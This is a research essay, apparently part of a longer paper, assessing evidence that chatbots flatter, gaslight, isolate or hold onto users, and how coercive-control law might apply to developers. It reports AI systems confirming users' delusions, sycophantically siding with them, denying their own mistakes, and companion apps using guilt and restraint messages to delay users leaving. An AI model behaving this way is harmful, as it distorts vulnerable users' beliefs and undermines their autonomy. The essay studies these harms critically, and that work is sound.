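When a developer knows that optimization has produced a harmful behavior and lets it continue, the behavior can become the developer's own conduct. When OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, a few testers were uneasy about the model and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, which is closer to carelessness than to intent. By the following Sunday, it could see that the model was misbehaving. If it had kept the update because users liked it, the flattery would still have come from training, but continuing it would have been OpenAI's choice. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers are responsible for safety even when their systems behave unpredictably, so failing to check for such behavior doesn't excuse a developer.

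Knowing about a harm is still different from aiming at it. A company that knowingly profits from its users' isolation is like Bob, who knew what his fire would do to Alice's car. The company is to blame for the isolation even though it didn't seek it. But if it chose the score because the score rewards isolation, people at the company intend the isolation, and we don't need a theory of machine intention to say that someone is seeking control.

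*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that one can impute an AI's intention from its designers, the product, the user or foreseeable effects. That may be useful to a court, but it can't make a persona feel contempt for anyone. A developer that knows about the harm, however, can hold such attitudes. Managers who read reports of users in distress and don't care are disregarding people whose interests they know about. A company that assures parents its product is safe, while knowing otherwise, betrays them in the ordinary sense.

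| Group | Feature | What it takes | If the developer knows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needs only optimization | Repetition | A reply that scores well | Leaving it in place becomes a choice |
| | Targeting | A score that differs between users, and a cue that separates them | The company knowingly exploits the people who match the cue |
| | Guilt appeals | Examples in the training text, and a score that favours them | Leaving them in place becomes a choice |
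| Depends on one's theory of aims | Seeking control | Behaviour that adapts to keep or subordinate the user; on stricter views, planning or a desire as well | Knowledge alone adds blame; choosing the score for this purpose gives people at the company the aim |
| Needs an intending agent | Contempt | A low view of someone whose interests one understands | The company can show it by knowingly disregarding users |
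| | Betrayal | Someone who owed loyalty and could have kept faith | The company can commit it by breaking its own assurances |
| | Blame | Someone who could have seen reasons to stop | It falls on the company, and the persona still can't bear it |

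## Whether chatbots weaken or inflate users' trust in their own judgment

Training on users' approval should mostly produce chatbots that make people surer of themselves, because few people approve of being told that their memory is bad. Gaslighting lowers the target's self-trust, so if chatbots mainly raise people's confidence, "gaslighting" is the wrong word for most of the harm, however serious that harm is.

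### A week of conversations with Claude

The largest body of evidence comes from an Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger model rated the rest on several scales, from none to severe. The most relevant scale, "reality distortion potential", measures a conversation's potential to leave the user with false beliefs. A conversation is rated severe if, for example, Claude confirms a delusion. The larger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time. This is a loose test because there are only four levels, so a model could pass it while rating many moderate cases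 severe.

About 0.076% of conversations, or one in 1,300, were severe. In 0.048%, or one in 2,100, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief, such as acting on it. These are shares of conversations, and someone who talks to Claude every day has hundreds of them in a year, so the share of users affected could be considerably higher. Sharma and colleagues think the second figure is probably too low, because people may not return to tell the chatbot what they did next.

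The researchers then sorted 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential by what had happened in them. Most often, Claude had validated something the user already believed, and it rarely made things up. In one group, users thought that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were watching them, and Claude treated ordinary coincidences as proof, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain". These users kept asking "am I crazy?" and built on each reassurance, much as Allan Brooks did with ChatGPT.

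About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, the highest rate of any subject area. In some of the severe cases, Claude called users' partners "toxic", "narcissistic" or "gaslighting" based only on the user's account. Some people now get the vocabulary of abuse from a chatbot that uses it to explain their quarrels. These explanations flatter the user, though they will sometimes be right.

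Sharma and colleagues applied the same scales to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. That fits flattery much better than gaslighting, which left Paula crying on the floor over the hidden picture.

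### Logs from 19 users who came to harm

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied severe cases, using chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots or whose families did. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and most of the chats were with GPT-4o. The researchers developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots wrote, and had Google's Gemini apply them to every message. To check the results, they had three people judge each of 560 messages. Gemini agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time.

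Averaged across users, 65% of the chatbots' messages praised or encouraged the user, and 37.5% gave the user or the user's ideas some grand significance. The first figure is much more reliable. When people checked Gemini's labels, they agreed with 15 of 18 for praise but only 4 of 13 for grand significance. The chatbots endorsed implausible beliefs in 29% of their messages and users did so in 16% of theirs, though chatbot messages also tend to be longer. Gemini marked about 2.7% of chatbot messages as explaining away evidence against the user's belief, but by majority vote the human reviewers found no examples in the sample for that code, so the true rate is unknown.

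These logs are good evidence that flattery accompanies delusions, but poor evidence that the classic pattern is rare, because none of the 28 codes covers a chatbot that blames the user or denies what it said earlier. Moore and colleagues also excluded logs with no sign of delusion, so the sample would have left out a user who had come to doubt her memory but showed no delusions.

Inferring users' certainty from chat logs is also risky. All 19 users wrote things implying that the chatbot was sentient, but *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) lists ten attitudes that could explain such a remark, from pretence and play to delusion. Reasoning from a claim and holding to it despite contrary evidence are better signs of belief. At least some of the 19 acted on what they wrote, including one who decided to notify space agencies about a way of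 seeing into the future.

### Companions that mirror their users

The excerpts that users of companion chatbots post online also show a lot of affirmation. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) extracted more than 30,000 conversations, with a median of five turns, from screenshots posted in 2022 and 2023 on Reddit forums for Replika, Character.AI, Chai and similar apps. They used software to score each turn for eight emotions. When a user's message scored higher on an emotion, the chatbot's reply tended to score higher on it too, most strongly for joy and love. Overall, the chatbots expressed more joy and optimism than the users, and less anger and disgust.

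The chatbots also went along with abuse, in roughly 60–70% of cases when users turned sexual or violent and in about 45% when users harassed them. They seldom refused. These percentages are rough because GPT-4.1 did the classification and matched human annotators only 61% of the time.

A chatbot that mirrors a user's anger at her sister gives her no reason to reconsider. But a chatbot can match her mood without agreeing with her, and the study doesn't measure self-trust. It also offers some evidence for the opposite pattern, in which chatbots weaken users' trust in their own judgment. Chu and colleagues conclude that users overwhelmingly start the harmful talk, but in the first turn 679 chatbots crossed the threshold for harassment, compared with 827 users. Chatbots that insult users could well wear down their confidence, though many of these users were probably playing, and forum members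 mostly found the results funny.

### Experiments on sycophancy

We can't tell from logs whether the chatbot made anyone more confident. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

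They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real quarrel of their own with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

| Experiment | Change in feeling "in the right" | Change in willingness to repair the relationship |
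| --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dispute, varying how human the reply sounded | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, varying whether the reply supposedly came from a person or an AI | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The numbers are differences between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions on a seven-point scale. Telling people that a human had written the reply made no significant difference. In the experiment that varied the supposed source, the effect was stronger among people who thought their adviser was objective. A possible explanation, from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, is that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

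The experiments compare two kinds of chatbot, so they don't show how sure people would have been with no chatbot. Part of the gap in confidence may come from non-sycophantic replies that made people doubt themselves. In the imagined disputes, most readers thought the person was in the wrong, so that doubt was reasonable, and a chatbot that causes it isn't necessarily gaslighting anyone.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports user studies in which people's confidence in their opinions rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale after a short discussion with an AI. The rise didn't differ significantly between sycophantic and objective versions. Perhaps talking something through makes people surer whatever the other party says. The discussions may also have been too short for sycophancy to matter, since they averaged only 3.4 exchanges. But someone can be sure that she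 was right about a quarrel and still have little faith in her judgment generally, and the experiments mainly measured the first kind of confidence.

### Chatbots that deny their own mistakes

Bing's insistence that the year was 2022 is still the clearest recorded example of the classic pattern, but there are smaller ones. *Metadata Augmentation using NLP, Machine Learning and AI chatbots* (2025), a comparison of software tools, includes screenshots in which GPT-4o maintained that a list it had written had 70 lines when it had 72, then acknowledged the right number. The caption describes GPT-4o as trying to "gaslight the user". In another screenshot, Claude Sonnet 3.5 blamed its own miscount on "human error". Neither reply is likely to make users doubt their own minds, because they can count the lines themselves.

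Assistants seem to back down more often than they insist they are right. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) describes a user who asked a Llama model for links to its sources and got excuses. When the user complained that the excuses made no sense, the model apologized again, more specifically.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Are More Easily Gaslighted Than You Think*, tested what happens when the user misleads the chatbot. They told three models, OpenAI's o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that their answers were wrong, and accuracy fell by 25–29% on average. Newer models may hold out better. A chatbot that gives in so easily is unlikely to argue a user out of a correct memory, but it will confirm her mistakes if she repeats them firmly enough.

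Chatbots also contradict themselves about what they can do. One user in the study by Moore and colleagues complained that the chatbot sometimes claimed to have access to something and sometimes denied it, and wrote, "I don't know what to believe with you anymore." As Klein's learning model would predict, this user had lost trust in the chatbot, which is healthier than self-doubt.

Isolated denials of error do therefore occur, but nobody seems to have estimated how common they are. *MHSafeEval* counts it as gaslighting when an AI counsellor gets clients to distrust their own memory, feelings or judgment, and it would help if researchers looked for the same thing in real logs. They should probably start with companion apps, where users find it hardest to check a disputed memory.

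### Messages that treat users as unwell

OpenAI and Anthropic have both added safeguards for users who may be in a mental health crisis. Some users have complained that the resulting messages treat them as unwell when they are fine, and a few call this gaslighting. The evidence is mostly forum posts, which don't show how often this happens or whether anyone came to doubt their sanity. Chu and colleagues mention a backlash against limits on erotic and self-harm content, but anger about a restriction is different from self-doubt.

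Many of the alarms would probably be false, though. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 30,000 conversations, it would flag 90 of the 100 with such signs and 299 of the rest, so about three quarters of the people who got the message wouldn't need it.

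How much this matters depends on the wording. "You seem to be losing touch with reality" makes a claim about the user's mind, which a helpline number does not, and a user who trusts the chatbot might take it seriously. If the claim is false and the chatbot had poor grounds for it, the message is closer to Kirk-Giannini's definition of gaslighting than any amount of flattery. But the same message would have been true of Brooks, and it might have saved him two weeks. If companies make their chatbots less flattering, the chatbots will probably send more such messages to people who are well.

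### Whether flattery can undermine someone

One can still try to read the flattery cases as gaslighting, because a person can become more confident in a particular belief while trusting their own judgment less. Brooks became very sure of his mathematics but kept asking ChatGPT for reality checks, which suggests he didn't trust himself to tell a discovery from a fantasy. On this reading, he lost the ability to check his belief without ChatGPT.

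Some of the conversations in *Who's in Charge?* fit this description. Users told Claude "I can't think for myself", or asked it whether to shower or eat first. Others sent messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, and a recurring phrase was "I should have listened to my own intuition". In conversations with some potential for distortion, signs of actual harm were more common when users treated Claude as an authority or were attached to it. None of this shows that Claude lowered anyone's self-trust. People who already doubt themselves have more reason to ask a chatbot what to do, and the study looked at single conversations, with no earlier measure of users' self-trust for comparison.

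If the effect is real, the concept of gaslighting would fit some users but not others. A woman who no longer dares to decide anything without her chatbot doubts her own judgment, as gaslighting victims do. But nobody told her that her judgment was bad, so even Kirk-Giannini's definition doesn't cover her.

A father who does all his son's homework and calls him a genius may leave him bad at mathematics but entirely sure of himself. The father has damaged his son's judgment without making him doubt it, which is a different harm from Paula's. The user who is certain that intelligence agencies are following him is more like the son. He trusts his own reading of events too much, and he can't check it because he dismisses everyone who disagrees.

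The distinction matters most when someone tries to help. A gaslit person needs to hear that her perceptions were sound. The same message would make things worse for a user with a delusion, who needs a reason to doubt his perceptions. If the delusion later collapses, he may well stop trusting himself. A friend who then tells him that he was gaslit would be only partly right, because his judgment did fail, even though the chatbot contributed to the failure.

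Not every loss of independence is a harm. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS. GPS usually gives her the right position, but a sycophantic chatbot will agree with her about where she is even when she is wrong, so she can't rely on it to catch her mistakes.

### A study that could decide it

Research is still needed that repeatedly measures self-trust and accuracy in the same people. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) uses part of this design. Its 557 participants tried to discover a rule with a chatbot's help, and the researchers measured whether they found it and how their confidence changed. However, finding an abstract rule is very different from having a two-year relationship with a companion chatbot.

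A better study would randomly assign people to use a sycophantic companion chatbot, a more critical one or none for six months. Every month, without the chatbot, they would answer questions with checkable answers, such as what they had said in a recorded conversation or what someone in a video was feeling. They would rate their confidence in each answer, then rate it again after the chatbot agreed. They would also rate how much they trusted their own judgment in general. In a few trials, the chatbot would wrongly contradict a trivial memory to test whether people stood by what they remembered, and the researchers would explain the deception afterwards.

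Suppose everyone starts out 70% confident and 70% accurate. With invented numbers, the possible outcomes look like this:

| Outcome after six months | Confidence alone | Accuracy alone | Confidence once the chatbot agrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaslighting | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| False confidence | 90% | 70% | 95% |
| Dependence that the user notices | 55% | 55% | 90% |
| Dependence that the user doesn't notice | 70% | 55% | 90% |

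In gaslighting, the user's judgment is as good as ever, but she has stopped trusting it. Current evidence on chatbots points mostly to false confidence, with some signs of dependence. The case of a user who notices her dependence remains debatable, because the chatbot caused her self-doubt but the doubt is accurate.

With about 400 people in each group, the study could detect an average change as small as about a fifth of a standard deviation. But it would probably include nobody who ends up like Brooks. To learn about people like him, researchers would have to follow a very large number of heavy users, starting before anything had gone wrong.

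## Whether chatbots isolate users and make it hard to leave

Someone can trust her own judgment completely and still be under another person's control, if he has cut her off from everyone else and she can't get away. Stark lists isolation among the tactics of coercive control, and he thinks the tactics together amount to entrapment. Researchers can look for both isolation and entrapment among chatbot users by measuring how much time users spend with other people and observing what happens when users try to leave.

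### What happens when a user says goodbye

The best evidence about leaving comes from De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first searched real conversations for 60 expressions, such as "gtg" and "ttyl", to see whether people say goodbye to chatbots. People had said goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot online since 2008, and in about 12% of those with two newer companions. In very long conversations the figure passed 50%. So an app can often detect that a user is about to leave, especially in a long conversation.

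The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and said goodbye. On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies to these goodbyes (37.4%) used at least one of six manipulative tactics. PolyBuzz (59%) and Talkie (57%) had the highest rates, followed by Replika (31%), Character.AI (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness companion made by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies. The abstract gives 37% as the rate for all 1,200 farewells, but including Flourish lowers it to 31%.

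Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without trying to keep them. It is less clear why the other apps try. Chai carries ads, which reward time spent in the app, yet its rate of clingy replies was less than half that of Replika, which has no ads. De Freitas and colleagues picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, so some of the clingy replies there may come from characters written to be clingy. They leave open whether the replies result from optimization, developers' instructions or something else.

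Three experiments followed, with 3,300 American adults according to the abstract, though the three samples add up to 3,458. In the main experiment, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie's reply, chosen at random, was either an ordinary goodbye or one of five tactics. People could then end the conversation by clicking a button or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on a fictional app and rated how likely they were to stop using the app.

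| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Seconds spent after the reply | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary goodbye | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 | 46 |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 | 60 |
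| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as before | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics. The ordinary goodbye in the last column was a cooler "Okay. That's all for now".)

All five tactics kept people chatting longer than an ordinary goodbye did. People sent an average of 0.23 further messages after an ordinary goodbye and 3.6 after the hint that Jessie had one more thing to say. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement comes from this comparison.

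Curiosity explained much of the extra time and writing after the "one more thing" reply. Anger explained some of the extra messages after every tactic but not the extra time, which is consistent with people sending a quick retort. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effect. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and in 75% of them the person said again that they were leaving. Many were just being polite. When Jessie described grabbing one person by the arm, they offered to come back after eight that evening.

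### Whether a delayed exit is control

These experiments show that a chatbot's message can get people to act against their stated wishes without giving them anything they enjoy. "Manipulation" seems a fair word for this and "control" too strong, since the most effective tactic added 82 seconds. The multiple of 14 is large mainly because people who got an ordinary goodbye wrote almost nothing.

The tactic that kept people longest was the one least like abuse, a hook similar to those television series have used to end episodes for decades. The replies that sound most like an abusive partner, neglect and restraint, held people for less time and made them much more inclined to quit. A violent man's partner has reason to believe him when he says "you're not going", but Jessie's users could see the button that ended the conversation. A third of those who wrote back after the restraint message objected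 to it, including one who asked, "Are you threatening me?"

In the toy calculation, the guilt-inducing goodbye spread because it scored higher. Real people did write back more after such messages, so a company that scores its chatbot on the next reply would probably select them. Scoring it on whether people still subscribe six months later might well select against the needy and forceful ones. But the curiosity hook and the milder "You're leaving already?" both kept people longer without a detectable rise in the wish to quit, so a company would have little commercial reason to remove them.

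An important gap in the experiments is that they did not test long relationships. The researchers paid Jessie's users to take part, and these users had known her for only 15 minutes. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the curiosity hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, but neither is much like a two-year relationship. De Freitas and colleagues accept that guilt might work on people with a deeper bond. Some of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed about their AI partners described companions that were reluctant to end conversations or said they were afraid of disappearing, and such messages often strengthened the attachment. One of Jessie's users wrote on Reddit that the reply was like an ex-girlfriend "who threatened to commit suicide if I left her".

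### Lonely users and lonely-making chatbots

Lonely people are more likely to want a companion, so users would be lonelier than other people even if chatbots had no effect on them. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, and that half of them and a tenth of the others get a companion app. The app's 180 users would include 100 lonely people, or 56%, compared with 12% of non-users. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) mentions a study that found a gap of this kind, in which 90% of student companion users were lonely, compared with 53% of similar students. Such a gap doesn't show whether the loneliness or the companion use came first.

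Random assignment can test whether chatbots isolate users, at least over a few weeks. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, report the full results of the three-week trial whose early data looked reassuring. They randomly assigned 183 people to talk to Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day, and found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, but the scale counted both helpful and harmful effects. In a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than Replika.

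*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. On average, people ended the trial slightly less lonely but socializing slightly less. No group went without a chatbot, so the season could have caused both changes.

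In the same trial, people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for where they had started. But people chose how long to talk, so heavier use may not have caused these outcomes. Someone whose boyfriend left her in the second week would probably talk to ChatGPT more and also be lonelier by the fourth. The conditions that the researchers assigned at random made only small differences, and not always the expected ones. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, but less dependent. People assigned the more emotionally engaging voice were less dependent than those who typed, although this advantage faded with heavy use.

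In the trial, an automated classifier found that about 23% of ChatGPT's text messages reminded people of the value of human connection, and about 15% suggested doing something with others. These rates are evidence against the idea that ChatGPT generally isolates people, but they come from short daily sessions with participants who didn't know the study's purpose. Participants used it for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, compared with about 14 hours for Allan Brooks.

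In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over a year about their ordinary chatbot use. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, more chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling disconnected later. They call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

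*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom responded again about 12 months later. Heavier use at the start was not directly linked to later well-being. But people still using it intensively a year later spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The effect is small. A user one standard deviation above average in intensity of use would be about 0.17 standard deviations lower in time spent with people, and through that about 0.02 standard deviations lower in well-being. The study measured chatbot use and in-person contact in the same survey, so low contact might have led to heavy use. For example, a user might have turned to Character.AI because his friends had moved away.

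These studies give more support to the claim that lonely people seek out chatbots than to the claim that chatbots make people lonely, though both are probably true to some degree. If chatbots do make people lonelier, the effect is likely to be small on average and larger for some. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who use companion chatbots for emotional support.

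In Stark's theory, a controlling husband isolates his wife by driving her friends away or forbidding her to see them. Even if chatbot use were proven to leave people with less company, that would not be isolation in this sense, because a chatbot that takes up someone's evenings, as television does, neither drives friends away nor forbids contact with them. Messages that turn a user against his family would be much closer to Stark's meaning. The families' lawsuits allege such messages, which surveys of loneliness can't detect but chat logs might.

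### Dependence in chat logs and forum posts

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, studied 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, excluding histories that were purely role-play. They listed 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance and, separately, 35 harms that can arise through a relationship with a chatbot. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories, and at least one of the harms appeared in 10.5%.

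The 63.2% sounds worse than it is. The two commonest behaviours were treating the chatbot as a genuine companion and telling it about one's private life, which most people do with anyone they like. Nguyen and colleagues say themselves that neither is harmful on its own. The behaviours that matter most for coercive control were rare:

- Five users claimed that the chatbot met their needs as nobody else could.
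- Five wrote that they had no need to talk to other people.
- One showed a compulsion to return.

The harms the researchers found included one divorce and one case in which the chatbot displaced a human relationship. But they also describe a chatbot that encouraged a woman with a difficult stepfather to seek support from other people.

The low counts are weak evidence, because a person who has stopped seeing friends may never mention it to a chatbot. Also, half of the 63 people whose files had usable dates had histories that spanned no more than a few hours. Dependence was very uneven, with five histories containing about 61% of the messages that showed any of the 14 behaviours. If something like captivity exists, it is probably among users like those five. One woman, who treated a chatbot called Alaric as her romantic partner, felt guilty that she hadn't made enough time for it and worried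 that it no longer cared whether she came back.

The researchers also tested whether open-source language models could spot the 14 behaviours automatically. The models did reasonably well on 12 of them but missed every example of the other two, which were having no need to talk to others and compulsive return. There were only six examples of these two behaviours, which is weak evidence of what a better detector could do. For now, a company that relied on such a tool would detect people confiding in a chatbot but miss the two behaviours closest to isolation and being unable to leave.

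Forum posts provide more cases but less certain evidence. Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, used a language model to extract 8,207 interactions with AI companions from nearly 250,000 Reddit posts. The model assigned each companion a role, such as friend, soulmate or coach, and checked for six signs of behavioural addiction, including mood changes, withdrawal and disruption to daily life. Disruption to daily life was most common with coaches (25% of interactions) and guardians (19%), while romantic partners were more associated with mood changes (38%) and attachment (15%).

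These results don't show that coaches are the more addictive product. People may look for a coach because their work or marriage is already in trouble, and a model can't easily separate that trouble from the chatbot's effects using a single post. The threshold for a sign of addiction was also low. In one of the paper's examples, a user sent an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and was then blushing and distracted at work, which counted as two signs. Agarwal and colleagues stress that these are inferences from posts, not diagnoses.

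Some users try to quit and fail, and for them addiction seems a better model than coercive control. A man who deletes an app every Sunday and reinstalls it on Monday is having a hard time leaving, but like a smoker, he can struggle to quit even if nobody wants him to stay.

### Users who benefit, and users who steer

De Freitas, whose team found the manipulative goodbyes, also worked on the best-known research on the benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. In one part of the research, people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. De Freitas and his colleagues think companions help largely because people feel heard. He told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that chatbots for the loneliest groups, including older people and young men, would need careful prompting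 and perhaps regulation.

This doesn't contradict the year-long studies. A conversation can cheer someone up that evening even if a year of such conversations leaves him with fewer friends, which is presumably what the title of the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* means. But if a person would otherwise have spent the evening alone, the companion doesn't replace time with other people, so it is wrong to call it isolating.

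Some users also have considerable control over their companions. Users studied by Lee and colleagues keep documents about the relationship outside the app, use agreed "anchor words" to bring back a companion's old manner, and rewrite its instructions when it behaves badly. In a survey of 43 such users, respondents rated their own influence on the relationship above the company's. They mostly adapt the companion to themselves, unlike a woman living with a controlling man, who adapts to him. Five of the 13 interviewees had human partners, and one said the AI relationship had made her more social with people. Another hid the romance from her adult children, which is how isolation can start, though she did so because they might disapprove.

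These are committed, technically confident people who volunteered to talk about a relationship they value. A lonely teenager who doesn't know that users can edit a companion chatbot's instructions is in a weaker position.

### Grief over withdrawn models

Users have much less control over the underlying model. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 with little warning, and many people with AI partners found that the companion they knew was gone. Some described it as silenced or "lobotomized". Many began to watch their wording to avoid triggering the new safety messages. Posts on their Reddit forum, which had been growing slightly more positive, gradually became more negative. Users had grieved similarly after Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023 and after Soulmate closed, when some reported anxiety and trouble sleeping.

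This grief is good evidence of attachment, but it can't show what kind of relationship users had lost, because people grieve for cruel partners as well as kind ones. It therefore doesn't prove that companies hold their users captive, as critics sometimes claim. Captivity also means being prevented from leaving, and here the company ended or changed a relationship that users wanted back.

The episodes show most clearly that the company can change such a relationship overnight. But many of those users responded by taking their notes to a rival's product and rebuilding the companion there. The people most attached to the companion were thus among the readiest to leave the company, which is hard to explain if attachment is what keeps users there. A company that wanted to keep them could make the notes harder to take elsewhere, and that would be a more worrying sign than users' grief, however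 intense.

### Measured, alleged and absent

| Element of coercive control | Status | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure not to leave | Measured | Common on five companion apps; delays people by about a minute, and three of the five tactics tested make them want to quit |
| Dependence | Measured, mostly by self-report | Low for most users, intense for a few |
| Less time with other people | Measured, but the cause is unclear | Goes with heavy, lasting use; lonely people also choose chatbots |
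| Turning users against family and friends | Alleged in lawsuits | Some quoted messages fit, but nobody knows how common they are |
| A company's plan to isolate users | Only alleged | Studies of users can't show what a company intended |
| Blocked exit | Absent | Users can close or delete the app, and 108 of the 439 people in the Character.AI follow-up had stopped using it |
| Punishment for leaving or disobeying | Absent | None of these studies found a chatbot or company that could carry out a threat |

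The figure of 108 deserves some weight. People who had used Character.AI mainly for companionship, or who had confided in it more, were no more likely than others to be still using it a year later. If emotional closeness trapped users, these people should have been more likely to stay. That result might change if it included the people who didn't answer the second survey, or if a study looked at the few users who talk to a chatbot for most of the day. On present evidence, though, the elements that researchers have measured would also fit a gambling app or an online game. Still missing are the two elements that make coercive control a crime against liberty, a blocked exit and the fear of punishment.

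## What intention and effect mean for liability and regulation

Several countries have made coercive control a crime. Prosecutors there must prove that the offender had a close relationship with the victim and a guilty state of mind (the "mental element"), but not that the victim was prevented from leaving. Depending on the jurisdiction, the mental element means intending a result, being reckless about it, or failing to realize what a reasonable person would have realized.

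### Coercive control as a crime

England and Wales were the first to criminalise coercive control, in the Serious Crime Act 2015. A person commits the offence by repeatedly or continuously controlling or coercing someone with whom they are "personally connected", if the behaviour has a serious effect on the victim and the offender knows or ought to know that it will. An effect is serious if the victim fears violence on at least two occasions, or if alarm or distress substantially disrupts their daily life.

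Under the Domestic Abuse (Scotland) Act 2018, the offender must intend to cause a partner or former partner physical or psychological harm, or be reckless about causing it. A reasonable person must also think the harm likely, though it doesn't have to happen. Behaviour counts as abusive if, for example, its purpose or likely effect is to isolate the partner or make them dependent on the offender. New South Wales, whose offence took effect in July 2024, has the strictest test, because the offender must intend to coerce or control a current or former intimate partner.

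These differences would matter for the imaginary company that keeps a clingy goodbye message after learning that some users are cancelling plans with friends, and later tells its chatbot to criticize those friends. Leaving the relationship aside, the company would reach the required state of mind at different points:

| Place | Required state of mind | Maximum prison sentence | When the company would have it |
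| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| England and Wales | Knows or ought to know that the behaviour will have a serious effect | 5 years | Probably once it hears about the cancelled plans, if the effect on those users is serious |
| Scotland | Intends physical or psychological harm, or is reckless about it | 14 years | Probably once it sees a risk of harm and carries on |
| New South Wales | Intends to coerce or control | 7 years | Only when it sets out to isolate users |

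The company would still not be guilty anywhere, because of the relationship requirement. British law usually counts a company as a person, but a company can't be anyone's spouse or former partner. A persona can seem like a partner, but it isn't a legal person and can't commit a crime. Nor can a prosecutor establish the offence by combining the persona's relationship with the company's state of mind.

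Legislators set this limit because English harassment law already covered strangers and former partners but worked badly for couples who were still together. Without the limit, the "ought to know" test could make a demanding employer a criminal. The limit does not protect a man who uses an AI agent to control his wife, because he is still her husband.

A criminal law against psychological control need not require a domestic relationship. Since 2024, French law has made it a crime to put or keep someone in a state of psychological subjection through serious or repeated pressure, or through techniques that can impair their judgment, if this seriously damages their health or leads them to do something seriously harmful. Legislators had cults in mind, and French law can hold organizations criminally responsible. The offence is a closer model for a chatbot company than the domestic offences are,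 but prosecutors would still have to prove intent.

### What the Garcia ruling decided

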